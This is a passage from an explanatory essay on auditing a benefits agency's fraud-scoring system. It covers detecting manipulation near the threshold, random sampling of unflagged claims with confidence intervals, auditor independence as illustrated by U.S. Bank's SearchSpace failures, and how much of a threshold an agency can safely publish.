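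Some changes, such as retraining the model, can remove as many flags as they add, so they don't show up in the total number of flags. To detect such changes, the agency can keep a fixed set of 500 old claims and run them through a test copy of the live system every week. Their scores should stay exactly the same until the register records a new model.

Comparing the number of cases just below and just above the threshold can reveal manipulation. About 300 claims a month score 88 or 89, roughly 150 at each score. If an auditor found 240 claims at 89 and only 40 at 90, someone might be editing claims to keep them away from caseworkers, or fraudsters might have learned how to stay just below the threshold.

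The agency can also use the same cases to measure how a flag affects claimants. Claimants who score 89 and 90 are probably much alike, but the agency pays the first group automatically and makes the second wait. If 2% of legitimate claimants just below the threshold withdraw their claims, compared with 9% just above it, the review is probably driving away people who are entitled to the money. A count of wrong refusals would not include them. The agency would need to combine many months of claims to be confident of such a difference.

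### Sampling below the threshold

To find out how much fraud the agency is missing, somebody has to examine a random sample of the claims it paid automatically, because none of those tests shows this.

Of the agency's 99,000 unflagged claims a month, 1,400 are fraudulent, or about 1.4%. A random sample of 300 should therefore contain about four. Suppose the sample contains none. The highest rate of fraud that is still reasonably consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which

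(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* = 0.99%. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the sample size, here 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1.4%, a sample of 300 would contain no fraud only about one time in 70.

Such a result would rule out the worst possibilities, but it wouldn't show that the agency catches most fraud, because 1% of 99,000 claims is 990 frauds a month, more than the 600 that the model flags. Reporting the result as "no fraud found below the threshold" could therefore mislead readers.

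An estimate based on four frauds is also very uncertain. The Wilson interval for 4 out of 300 runs from about 0.5% to 3.4%, or from roughly 500 to 3,300 frauds a month. If the agency instead examined 100 claims every month for a year and found 17 frauds among the 1,200, the interval would narrow to about 0.9% to 2.3%. At half an hour each, this would take 50 hours a month, half the caseworkers' spare time. The monthly checks would also show whether fraud below the threshold was rising.

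A senior caseworker should settle the results, as with the sample of changed cases. Mistakes matter even more here, because caseworkers who upheld 30% of wrong suspicions would label more than 90 of the 300 claims as fraudulent. The agency should keep paying everyone in the sample during the check, since they were chosen at random.

U.S. Bank, by contrast, sampled 47 items that all fell less than 10% below the alert threshold. Such a sample is a good way to learn whether to move a threshold slightly, but it provides no information about items further below it. The agency should therefore sample separately from the 2,000 claims scoring 80 to 89, where 22.5% are fraudulent, and from the 97,000 scoring below 80, where about 1% are.

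It must then weight the results by the size of each group. If it took 150 claims from each and pooled them without weighting, it would expect about 35 frauds in 300, or nearly 12%. Applying that rate to all 99,000 claims would give more than 11,600 frauds a month, over eight times the real number. A fraud team that wanted a lower threshold could present that figure without inventing any data.

### Who should audit

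U.S. Bank, whose penalties came to $613 million, shows why the people who run a system shouldn't be the ones to check it. In 2008 the OCC found that the bank had not properly validated SearchSpace. By 2010 the bank had validated it, but the person responsible was too closely involved with the system to be independent. The SearchSpace manager then wrote the next validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation" of having validated anything. The manager admitted that a regulator might eventually force the bank to hire outside auditors, but said this would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

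For most purposes, an internal auditor from another part of the organisation is enough, if they can read the live settings and choose the samples. An auditor who works only from files that the fraud team selects will see what that team wants to show. The audit report should also go directly to the board, not through the managers it concerns. At U.S. Bank, the official responsible for the caps removed them from the chief executive's presentation.

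The critical tier also needs an outside audit, perhaps every two years and after any major change. Outside auditors are more expensive and know less about the work. A firm that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should receive the full report and be able to ask for a different auditor. The team should include someone who has handled real claims, since the examiner who finally found U.S. Bank's limits knew the bank from the inside. But former employees shouldn't audit decisions they took part in.

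Auditors also need to ask about resources. In its case against U.S. Bank, the government sought an order requiring the bank to meet with FinCEN each year for two years, explain why its staffing was sufficient and describe its independent tests. For the invented agency, the equivalent would be comparing the number of flagged claims with the caseworkers' hours every time the threshold changes.

### What an agency can publish

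Publishing a threshold can help people evade it, as organisations often say, when they can easily control the number being compared with it. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and because this limit is public, some people split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below it. A fraudster who knows that the agency reviews claims scoring 90 or more learns little, because the score depends on many things and the agency doesn't reveal it. Evasion becomes easier if the agency publishes which details raise the score and by how much, or lets people submit trial claims and see the result.

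The argument for secrecy is weaker still in facial recognition. Suspects can't choose how their faces score against a custody photograph, and several British forces already publish their thresholds for live cameras. To justify keeping the Police National Database's threshold secret, the Home Office would have to explain why that system is different.

The hypothetical agency could safely publish most of its register each year. The public version would include the number of flags and the share that were correct, the catch rate, the estimated amount of missed fraud, the differences between groups, and every approved or rejected change with the office that decided it. The agency could round the figures and leave out details of frauds it is still investigating. Announcing that the model catches only 30% of fraud might tempt a few people to commit it, but without that figure the public can't tell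 whether the reviews are worth the trouble they cause legitimate claimants.

If the agency has good reason to keep a current threshold secret, it can publish the number a year after the threshold goes out of use. The auditor and the regulator should have the number from the first day, and so should a court that hears a claimant's challenge.
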